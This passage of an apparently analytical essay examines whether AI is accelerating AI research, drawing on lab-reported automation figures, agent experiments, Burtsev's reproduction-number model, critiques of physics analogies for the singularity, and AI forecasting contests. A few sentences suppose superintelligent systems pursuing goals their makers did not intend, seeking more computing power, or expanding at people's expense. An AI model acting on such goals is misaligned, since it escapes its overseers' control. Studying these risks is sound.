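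Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

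### What the laboratories count

Most other evidence consists of figures that the laboratories report about themselves. Anthropic calculates that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines that entered production and that the company could trace to Claude. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

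Anthropic says eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Code is only one input to research, and people still have to review it, which has already become a bottleneck at the company. The contrast with METR's study is large: eight times as much code by the spring, and progress about twice as fast by the autumn.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover research as a whole, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The 26% figure mentioned earlier is the share of the company's AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this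 share was less than 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

By this measure, almost all of Anthropic's AI research is now hybrid. The index, which Anthropic compiled from internal messages and documents, does not measure how much faster the research goes, because AI could lead a quarter of the work without doing any of the tasks that delay the rest. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI.

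The absence of fully autonomous research is also little reassurance. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.

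An hour of agent work does not equal an hour of human work, so the ratio does not mean that OpenAI had quadrupled its research staff. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these figures.

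OpenAI reports that its agents' success on research tasks generally rose between January and July. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The two accounts may rest on different sets of tasks, but they show that heavier use of agents does not establish that the agents are getting better at research.

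### Agents given real research problems

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

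A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues tested an AI agent on code that people had already improved in a public competition to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews that human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run, but they suggest that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then run out of them, which would weaken the loop when a laboratory tried to rely on it.

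Anthropic has also tested agents on a more open problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers, and measured how much of that gap was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

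*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) removed more of this support. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from unpublished research and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected the results in both case studies. Two cases are very few, but this pattern is what one would expect if judgement were the bottleneck.

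Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed AI models only the work up to that point, and asked them to propose the next step. Another AI model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether this proposal was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In a further 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% does not mean that AI now has better judgement than the researchers, because it comes only from moments when they had gone off course.

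### The data that would decide it

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish measurements that would replace the guesses in their calculation. McCandlish's worry about helping competitors applies more to technical details than to yearly totals and spending shares, which would reveal little about how anyone trains a model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes similar requests and also proposes tracking how researchers divide their time.

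| Data requested | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving, and so whether the threshold is nearer 7% or 15% |
| Total research spending each year, adjusted for the prices of chips and labour, or growth in each type of spending | How fast research effort is growing, which is the other half of the returns ratio |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Whether headcounts give a misleading picture of research effort |
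| Spending on running AI for research | Whether AI does a large enough share of research for better models to matter much. No public figures exist |
| Randomised trials of researchers using weaker and stronger models | What an index point is worth, without relying on staff polls |
| Trials that vary a team's labour and its computing power for experiments | How soon a shortage of chips would stop an acceleration |
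| Gains from new algorithms at several sizes of training run | Whether better algorithms would keep raising capability if training compute stopped growing |
| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems, at different budgets | Whether returns to AI research collapse after the easy improvements, and whether human help prevents this |
| AI companies' revenue, and how their cost of raising money changes as models improve | How strongly better AI pays for more chips and data |

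The trials that vary labour and computing power would be expensive, so the economists suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, the shortage of chips that limits human researchers would soon limit AI systems doing research too.

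## What the analogies from physics do and do not support

Nobody can yet measure the feedback loop in AI research well, so writers often compare it to physical phenomena such as a black hole, a phase transition or a chain reaction. Such a comparison helps a forecaster if the working parts of the physical system have measurable counterparts in AI progress. Otherwise, it can't support a date or a probability.

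### The two parts of a black hole

A black hole is a region that nothing can leave, not even light. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts a singularity at the centre of a black hole, where a falling object's path ends after a finite time and the theory cannot extend it further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there. They treat infinities in other theories the same way. Newton's theory gives an infinite gravitational force at zero distance from a point mass, and nobody thinks any real object produces one.

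The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing can escape. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it is about three kilometres from the centre. General relativity still works there. A person who falls through the horizon notices nothing unusual and her watch runs normally, but no signal she sends afterwards can get out. Someone watching from a distance receives her signals at longer and longer intervals and never sees her cross.

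### What Vinge, Musk and Altman meant

Vinge wrote in 1983 that the transition would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*), meaning that the world would pass beyond human understanding. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the singularity without mentioning black holes, as "a point where our models must be discarded". The centre of a black hole suits this meaning because general relativity breaks down there. But the failure of a model does not establish how strange the world itself will be.

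Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, uses both the centre and the horizon of a black hole as analogies. He compares the centre, where density becomes infinite or meaningless, with minds so far beyond ours that measures such as IQ stop making sense. That is a fair point about IQ, which ranks people against other people, but it is the scale that breaks down, as with the coordinate singularities discussed earlier. He uses the horizon to make two separate claims, that nobody can foresee what follows superintelligence and that nobody can go back.

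On 23 February 2025, Elon Musk posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'* reported that he uses "singularity" to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, but it included no explanation from him of the event horizon. He was clearer in January 2026, when he called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). This conflates a black hole's centre, the singularity, with its boundary, the event horizon, but his claim is about irreversibility.

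In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He meant something closer to a point of no return than a point beyond which the future can't be foreseen, since the same essay expects AI systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and describes most of the path ahead as lit. Fortune (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and Klainerman reads it as a metaphor for autonomous self-improvement. But Altman claimed only that today's tools help people build better AI, not that they independently rewrite their own code, and he called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

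Altman also wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it follows one smooth curve. A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, similarly compares Kurzweil's singularity to a black hole's horizon, which looks like a singularity from outside but always seems to be further down to someone falling in. The comparison describes living through rapid growth well, but it adds nothing to the forecast, because any exponential curve looks the same from every point along it.

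### Whether the horizon fits

A black hole's event horizon is a poor image of unpredictability, because it stops signals from getting out but doesn't stop anyone from calculating what happens inside. A physicist can work out what a person falling in will experience well beyond the horizon, until that person gets close to the singularity. People approaching superhuman AI are also in the falling person's position rather than a distant observer's, because they will see what happens next. The argument that human foresight ends at superhuman intelligence therefore needs other support.

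The horizon is a better image of irreversibility, but the cause is different. Nothing leaves a black hole because nothing travels faster than light. No such law prevents people from stopping AI research, and Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a decision not to build the next system. Vinge did argue that nobody could stop the research, because automation has such great economic and military advantages that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether competition would have that effect.

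An older idea from physics fits his argument better. In 1784, John Michell described a star so heavy that, under Newton's laws, its light could not escape. A rocket could still leave such a star if its engines kept firing. Competition could make AI progress similarly hard to reverse, so that stopping it would be possible but would take a large, continuous effort.

In physics, someone who had passed an event horizon could not know it from nearby measurements, because the horizon's position depends on the whole future, including what falls into the black hole tomorrow. If we take Altman's statement literally, nobody could have checked it when he made it.

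### Phase transitions

Water freezes at 0 °C under ordinary pressure. Temperature is the *control parameter*, the quantity that determines the water's state, and 0 °C is the threshold. Cooling water from 20 °C to 19 °C changes very little, but cooling it past the threshold rearranges its molecules.

Some writers treat the singularity as a transition of this kind, in which artificial minds take over from humanity. Johansen and Sornette's fit relies on a related comparison to a material about to break. But calling the singularity a transition, or fitting a date to it, does not establish which quantity has to pass which value. Computing power is an obvious candidate for the control parameter, though nobody has a well-supported theory of where its threshold would lie.

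The share of tasks that AI performs is a more promising candidate, because some growth models give it a threshold. In one of the earlier examples of hybrid research, growth accelerates by itself once AI does more than two thirds of the research tasks. Davidson and colleagues put the threshold at 13% of tasks across the economy. Both thresholds come from assumptions about research and production, not from the resemblance to ice.

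The analogy is weak in other ways too. An experimenter can cool water past its freezing point repeatedly, but the world will automate AI research only once. The experimenter also sets the temperature, whereas AI progress itself raises the share of tasks that AI can do. Freezing is sharp because a glass of water contains an enormous number of molecules. Leading AI research takes place in a few laboratories that automate one task after another, so there is little reason to expect an equally sharp change.

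Vinge used another comparison that involves a threshold, the shock wave in a fast-moving gas. Pressure changes travel at the speed of sound, so the air ahead of a slow aircraft begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives. The air ahead of a supersonic aircraft is undisturbed until the shock wave reaches it. The control parameter is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. Its counterpart might be the pace of AI progress divided by the pace at which institutions respond, though Vinge did not take the comparison this far. He noted that radical ideas had once taken decades to spread and now seemed to need only about eighteen months, but added that perhaps he was just losing his imagination. The comparison raises a reasonable question about how much warning there would be, but it provides no way to answer it.

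### Chain reactions and epidemics

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. If it is 1.5, the first 100 cases lead to 150 more, then 225, then about 338. If it is 0.8, they lead to 80, then 64, then about 51, and the outbreak fades after about 500 cases in total. Nuclear physicists count neutrons in the same way. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, and the reaction grows if on average more than one of them splits another atom.

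The speed of growth also depends on the time between generations. Most neutrons in a power reactor appear almost immediately after an atom splits, but a small share, less than 1%, appear seconds or even a minute later. Operators keep the reaction dependent on these late neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough to control even when the reproduction number is slightly above 1.

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, from August 2026, defines a reproduction number for AI research. His model covers a whole research organisation, including its people and chips. He measures its capability, x, by how cheaply it can do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so a 1% fall in cost raises x by about 0.01. Capability grows according to

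dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ

where b is the baseline pace, set by people, money and chips. The function f(x) falls as research gets harder, and e^Φ is the boost from AI. This boost depends on the level of capability a time τ earlier, because an improvement has to go into a new system before it can help with further research.

Three quantities determine whether a small improvement grows:

- The *recursive gain*, a, is the percentage by which research productivity would rise after a 1% improvement in capability if the whole benefit got through.
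- The *operational closure*, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that does get through. Some of it disappears when AI-generated ideas fail evaluation, wait for human review or never reach the next system.
- The *hardening rate*, h, which Burtsev writes σ, is the percentage by which further research gets less productive after a 1% improvement.

The reproduction number is

R = χa/h

Suppose a 1% improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, but only half of that gain is transmitted, while the added difficulty of research lowers productivity by 1%. Then R = 0.5 × 3/1 = 1.5, so the feedback outweighs the added difficulty. If AI does all the research in Jones's equation, the transmitted gain χa equals λ and h equals β, so R equals the returns ratio.

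R can be above 1 while people still do part of the work, because χ depends on how well the organisation uses AI's contributions. Klainerman, a mathematician who studies black holes, sets a stricter test. He compares self-improving AI with the attempt to make life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. By analogy, AI would pass only if it could keep improving itself without continuing human intervention, and he sees no evidence that it can. He may be right, but a hybrid system could pass Burtsev's threshold long before it passed this test.

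### How fast a small gain can grow

Suppose a discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If capability is growing at a speed v, harder research erodes this lead at a rate vh, while feedback from the lead a time τ ago adds to it. A lead that grows at a steady rate g satisfies

g + vh = vhR × e^(−gτ)

At R = 1 the solution is g = 0, so the lead neither grows nor shrinks. Because v multiplies both the erosion and the feedback, extra staff and chips can speed up progress without moving the threshold. When g is positive, the left-hand side is larger than vh, so R × e^(−gτ) must be above 1. This puts a ceiling on the growth rate:

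g < ln(R)/τ

At R = 1.5, ln(R) is about 0.405. With a six-month delay, the lead can grow by at most about 6.8% a month, so it takes at least 10 months to double. With a three-month delay, doubling takes at least 5 months. The table compares these limits with those for slower research.

| Rate at which research gets harder (vh) | Time for the lead to double, τ = 6 months | Time for the lead to double, τ = 3 months |
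|---|---|---|
| 5% a month | 40 months | 34 months |
| 20% a month | 18 months | 13 months |
| No limit | 10 months | 5 months |

Research gets harder faster in the lower rows because the laboratory makes more progress each month. More chips and staff can move the laboratory down the table, but only a shorter delay can bring the lead's doubling time below the 10-month limit. Halving the delay makes a large difference only when research is fast. Every row describes growth in the lead, and total capability may be growing at a quite different rate.

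Amplification can therefore begin long before anyone notices it, because the growth rate of the lead rises smoothly from zero as R passes 1. At R = 1.05 and a delay of six months, a lead needs at least seven years to double, and ordinary variation in progress could easily hide that growth. Observers could just as easily mistake other speedups for amplification, since a laboratory that buys far more chips may speed up sharply while R stays below 1.

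### Why amplification can end

An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. In Burtsev's model, a research approach similarly runs out of improvements. He sets the furthest level the approach can reach at x = 1 and assumes a hardening rate of h = 2/(1 − x), which is 2 at the start, 4 halfway and 10 at x = 0.8. If the transmitted gain stayed at 6, R would fall from 3 to 1.5 and then to 0.6. A new kind of AI could extend the limit and raise R again, so amplification might come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

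Burtsev ran this model with different recursive gains, a six-month delay and a χ that rises from 0.5 towards 1. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit and superintelligence at 80% of it, and chose the baseline pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback.

| Recursive gain, a | Highest R | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
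| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

These dates are only illustrative, because nobody has measured a, χ or h for AI research, but they show a weakness in using R = 1 as a warning line. In the run with a = 3, R is barely above 1 and drops back below it well before AGI, yet superintelligence arrives about 70 years earlier than without feedback. Lowering a to 2.8 would keep R below 1 throughout and delay superintelligence by only about two years. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from feedback that is not self-amplifying, which a forecaster who checked only whether R had passed 1 would miss.

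A shortage of chips can also delay what people can use, even if R doesn't change. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply grows by about 28% a year. If the world has only twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, the rest takes almost 16 years to build, longer than the 12 years of software progress in the run with a = 3. With eight times what AGI needs, the rest takes about 10 years, so the chips cause no delay.

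### Several laboratories at once

Shared improvements can lift a group's reproduction number above 1 even when each member's own number is below 1, as in the earlier example of two laboratories. Similarly, an epidemic can persist in two towns that keep reinfecting each other, even if it would die out in either town alone.

Two laboratories that are not self-amplifying on their own can become so together only if improvements pass in both directions. Suppose one laboratory has an internal number of 0.9, the other has 0.5, and each passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.3. Their joint number is about 1.06, so the pair is self-amplifying. If the second laboratory copied from the first but gave nothing back, copying would help it catch up, but the joint number would be 0.9 however much it copied.

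Burtsev modelled three arrangements. Closed laboratories with strong internal loops took about six years to get from AGI to superintelligence. An open group took less than three years, although each member's number was below 1 and research effort was 20% lower. Rival blocs with 20% more effort but slower exchange reached AGI first, then took about four and a half years. Burtsev chose the strength of every exchange himself, so these runs show only that sharing could matter more than effort.

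### What someone could measure

Forecasters can't measure anything using the black hole analogy, and they need a growth model to find the threshold for a phase transition. The reproduction number is more useful because each part of it corresponds to something a laboratory could record. The delay τ is probably the easiest to measure, since developers know how long a discovery takes to reach the next system. To estimate χ, they could follow a sample of AI-generated improvements and record how much of the benefit survives. Cunningham and colleagues ask for trials with weaker and stronger models, which would help to measure the quantity a. The hardening rate h is the extra effort needed for another equal gain with the same amount of AI help.

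AI research is still much harder to measure than an epidemic. Epidemiologists can count cases and often observe many generations within a few months. Improvements in AI vary greatly, and if each generation takes six months, five years contain only ten. The closest thing to a current estimate is a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, and its result could be above or below 1.

The model also has an advantage over the other comparisons because it can be tested. If careful measurements showed R well above 1 for several development cycles, but each small lead still shrank in the next cycle, Burtsev's account of the feedback would be wrong.

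## Whether human foresight ends at superhuman intelligence

The event horizon of a black hole is a poor analogy for unpredictability, so the claim that nobody can predict what happens after superhuman intelligence needs a separate argument. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his argument on how different such minds might be from ours.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge first noticed the problem among "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology could do. They could once set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead. By 1993, he wrote, their most careful extrapolations soon reached the unknowable, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

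Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind running faster, so a person could at least imagine what it would do with the extra time. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind, and Vinge compared people trying to understand one to goldfish trying to understand human beings. He expected such minds to communicate at far higher rates than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. Human ideas about the self, and even about good and evil, rest on the assumption that minds are separate, change little, and communicate through narrow channels. If that assumption fails, a forecaster has the wrong concepts, and more data will not help.

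If Vinge is right, people cannot even list the possible outcomes once superhuman intelligence exists. This is a much stronger claim than that the future is uncertain, because someone who is unsure about an election can still list the candidates and give each a probability.

A reference entry on the forum LessWrong gives a second argument for the thesis. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you could do the same things yourself, so you would be a superintelligence too. Since you are not one, you cannot always predict what it would do.

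### What a weak chess player can predict

A club player watching a chess master play an opponent rated 800 points lower cannot predict the master's moves. Even if she guessed each one correctly half the time, her chance of getting forty in a row would be about one in a trillion. But the ratings imply odds of 100 to 1, so, leaving draws aside, she can be about 99% sure that the master will win.

If she could name every move in advance, she could play those moves herself and would be as strong as the master. The second argument is therefore sound for moves, but it doesn't extend to results. The master picks each move because it helps to win, so she can be confident of the result without knowing the moves. Against an even stronger player, her guesses about the moves would get worse, but her prediction of the result would become more reliable. LessWrong similarly concludes that if we know a superintelligence's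 goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, but not how.

We can predict from ratings that a chess master will beat a weaker player, which is enough to refute the claim that a superior mind makes everything unpredictable. How far such predictions extend to superintelligence depends on how closely the world resembles chess. The rules of chess fix the goal, and the prediction would fail if someone had paid the master to lose. The rules also fix the possible results, whereas predicting that a superintelligent system will achieve its goal leaves open what happens to everything outside that goal. Ratings come from a long record of past games, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. Skill also has to affect the result, and in some games it has little effect beyond a low level, such as noughts and crosses, where a careful child can hold any opponent to a draw.

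The second argument also assumes that the predictor works unaided. Someone with a copy of a chess program that makes no random choices can predict all its moves by running the copy, without understanding any of them. This implies only that she and the copy together play as well as the program, which is true and creates no contradiction. Hybrid intelligence can therefore get past this limit, but only for a system that already exists and that people can copy.

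### Whether people could follow the explanation

The economist Robin Hanson collected replies to Vinge in 1998 and wrote one himself. He rejected the goldfish comparison because it treats intelligence as a single scale on which no creature can understand one far above it. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people have general language and can follow an explanation of almost anything. Groups also understand things that no single member does, and they already run systems too complex for any one person. Hanson expected our view of the future to become gradually less clear as the possibilities multiply, rather than end at a definite point.

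Damien Sullivan, who also replied, compared people and superior minds to computers with different amounts of memory. He conceded that some ideas might have too many parts for a human mind to hold. This concession matters because a forecaster cannot use an explanation that takes two hundred years to follow, even if every step is clear. Hanson's argument also concerns ideas that somebody has already had and can explain, but a forecaster needs them before then. Hanson gives good reason to doubt that people lack the necessary concepts, but he does not show that they could foresee much.

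Nick Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined three separate claims: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will exist, and that nobody can predict what follows. The first two could be true even if the third is false. Bostrom also noted that if nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world after superintelligence, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

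Hardly anyone behaves as if they believed that human foresight ends at superhuman intelligence. Hanson noticed that Vinge himself liked to think about what would come afterwards. In 1998 Yudkowsky came close to the strong thesis, arguing that neither evolution nor human game theory would be any guide, yet he also predicted that superintelligence would turn the Earth and the Sun into computing elements. He later worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with reliably good goals. LessWrong observes that predictions in that field tend to be like predicting that a stronger chess player will win without knowing which moves they will make.

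The science-fiction writer David Brin placed the singularity in a long line of dreams of transcendence, including Marxism, eugenics and nuclear power too cheap to meter, that had attracted clever people. He still thought it highly likely, because he found the alternative too awful to accept. The history of such dreams is a reason to be careful with a doctrine that excuses its followers from making checkable predictions, though neither of Brin's remarks is evidence about what people can foresee. Sandberg complained that the doctrine ended discussion, as "the will of God" does for believers.

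### Limits, costs, goals and ideas

The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed a modest standard: an event is predictable to some degree if we have reason to think some possibilities are more likely than others. Some aspects of a world with superintelligence meet this standard much more easily than others. The table applies the standard to an imaginary AI system, far more intelligent than any person, whose makers want it to cure a disease.

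| Basis for the prediction | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | The system cannot send instructions faster than light | Our physics is wrong |
| Economic constraints | It will need laboratories, materials and time | It finds a cheaper or faster substitute |
| Known goals | If a cure exists, it will probably find one | It has a different goal from the one its makers intended |
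| Content of new ideas | The cure will be a particular molecule | Almost any guess would be wrong |

Nielsen's best example of a physical limit dates from 1982, when two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on a future technology without knowing how it will work. Such limits are the most secure predictions available, but they reveal little about what life would be like. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about future institutions.

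The philosopher Max More expected economic constraints to produce "a Surge, not a Singularity". A superintelligence would need money, other people's cooperation and physical work, and would mostly have to move at the pace of slower organisations. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible. He made an exception for a world in which advanced robots and molecular manufacturing came first. That exception is large, because such machines would be built largely to remove slow human work. His argument also gives a reason to expect delay, but no way to predict what eventually arrives.

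Bostrom proposed predicting the future of the world from a superintelligence's goals, as in the chess case. He reasoned that the people who build a superintelligence will decide what it values, so a forecaster should ask which values influential people are likely to hold at the time. He suggested that the future has a small number of "tracks", each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies one of those values. This assumes that the builders pass on their values without serious mistakes. Even then, it could be very hard to work out which state best satisfies a value.

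In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) made a prediction about AI systems that does not require knowing their original goals. If many systems compete for limited computing power, those that seek more of it will tend to spread and the others will disappear, so eventually most of the survivors will seek it. This argument depends on competition. A single dominant system would face no such selection, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be many independent competitors.

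The content of new ideas, whether from humans or machines, is the hardest to predict, because describing a discovery in full means making it. A forecaster in 1900 could have expected physics to advance, but could not have written down general relativity. People have never had this kind of foresight, so they cannot lose it when machines overtake them, but more of the future could come to depend on ideas they cannot predict. If AI fits a century of technological progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a ten-year forecast will depend on as many unknown ideas as a hundred-year forecast would at the old pace.

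### A forecast period that keeps shrinking

This suggests a weaker thesis, that foresight never ends but covers less and less time. Take a forecaster who can reliably see three doublings of AI efficiency ahead. She can see three years ahead if each doubling takes a year, but only three months ahead if each takes a month. In the singular example from earlier, where doublings take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, the first three cover 21 months and the next three cover less than three months, so she foresees as much change as before but with far less warning. If no doubling can take less than a month, though, she can always see at least three months ahead.

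Vinge's evidence for the trend was his impression that radical ideas now spread much faster. How fast ideas spread is different from how far ahead people can see. A product that spreads quickly through the population along a familiar S-curve may be easier to forecast than one that stays among enthusiasts for decades.

Recent attempts to forecast AI are better evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works badly when the pace of progress is changing. However, AI's abilities tend to rise together, so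 several years of misses may amount to one large mistake.

Progress has also stalled and gone backwards, which a steadily shrinking period does not allow for. Alexander Chislenko, who also replied to Vinge, recalled that people had plotted explosive growth first in population and then in energy use, and that both had slowed. He suspected that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. Sandberg added that the world had lost some techniques, including Roman concrete, when civilisations collapsed, though he thought such losses were rare and that knowledge had grown over the millennia.

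When a field stalls, the period over which forecasts about it stay accurate can lengthen again. This helps forecasters little if they do not know when the stall will come. But the possibility of stalls means that the period need not shrink everywhere and forever. It also makes it unsafe to predict a date by extrapolating the shrinkage, and a small error in the growth exponent can already move that date a long way.

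How far ahead people can foresee also depends on the forecaster. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which "superforecasters", people with outstanding records, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Chislenko preferred the term "concept horizon" because any such limit depends on the observer, and he thought most people had already reached theirs.

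### Watching an explosion and living inside one

Hutter took the dependence on the observer further. He imagined a society of software minds, perhaps copies of human ones, living in a simulated world while people outside watch. He distinguished an *inward* explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computing hardware, from an *outward* explosion, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same efficiency.

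People watching an inward explosion could at first record what happens and replay it slowly. But if the simulated society runs 1,000 times faster than ours, a day's recording takes almost three years to watch at a speed people can follow. By then, the society has lived through another 2,700 years. Eventually their equipment also falls behind, and they can measure only coarse properties such as heat. Hutter added that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a society that stored and sent its data efficiently might not look intelligent from outside.

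An outward explosion would be easier to notice and far more dangerous, because the expanding computers would need the same resources as people. Hutter expected people to flee at first and then find they could not outrun it.

Life inside a virtual society could feel ordinary during an intelligence explosion. If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the computing power goes into adding inhabitants, each one thinks no faster than before. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might take place without either the inhabitants or outsiders observing it.

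If a society ran 1,000 times faster than ours, a forecaster inside it who could see three years ahead by her own clock would see only about 26 hours ahead by ours. The forecast period would shrink for people outside but not for her, even if her society were neither strange nor more intelligent than ours. Speed alone can take away useful foresight, so this part of Vinge's case does not require strongly superhuman minds.

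Hutter thinks linking people to computers would help only for a while, because a brain has limited capacity and the artificial part would end up doing nearly all the thinking. His account assumes fast growth in computing power and a society that runs in software, sealed off from the physical world. AI systems that had to wait for physical experiments and factories would stay closer to human speed.

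### An AI system wins the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems forecast the answers to questions about current events. Metaculus adds new questions each week and scores everyone as the answers become known (Metaculus, 2026). According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters in July 2026 put the chance of an AI system winning the summer Cup at 15%.

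Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, won the forecasting contest with an AI system that took him under 150 hours and cost a couple of thousand dollars. It beat hundreds of entrants, including the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* confirms that AI systems took the top two places. Another AI system came fifth. The questions covered subjects such as the price of oil, an outbreak of hantavirus and new restrictions on data centres.

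The Cup tests whether a forecaster can gather information quickly and turn it into sensible probabilities for events a few months away. AI has an obvious advantage in this. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) mentions a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Yet its author, who works with one of the start-ups, compares AI's results in such contests to those of exhibition matches. Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and Astral Codex Ten notes that luck plays a large part in any forecasting competition.

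Stricter comparisons suggest that AI systems forecast about as well as skilled humans. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, and two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate test.

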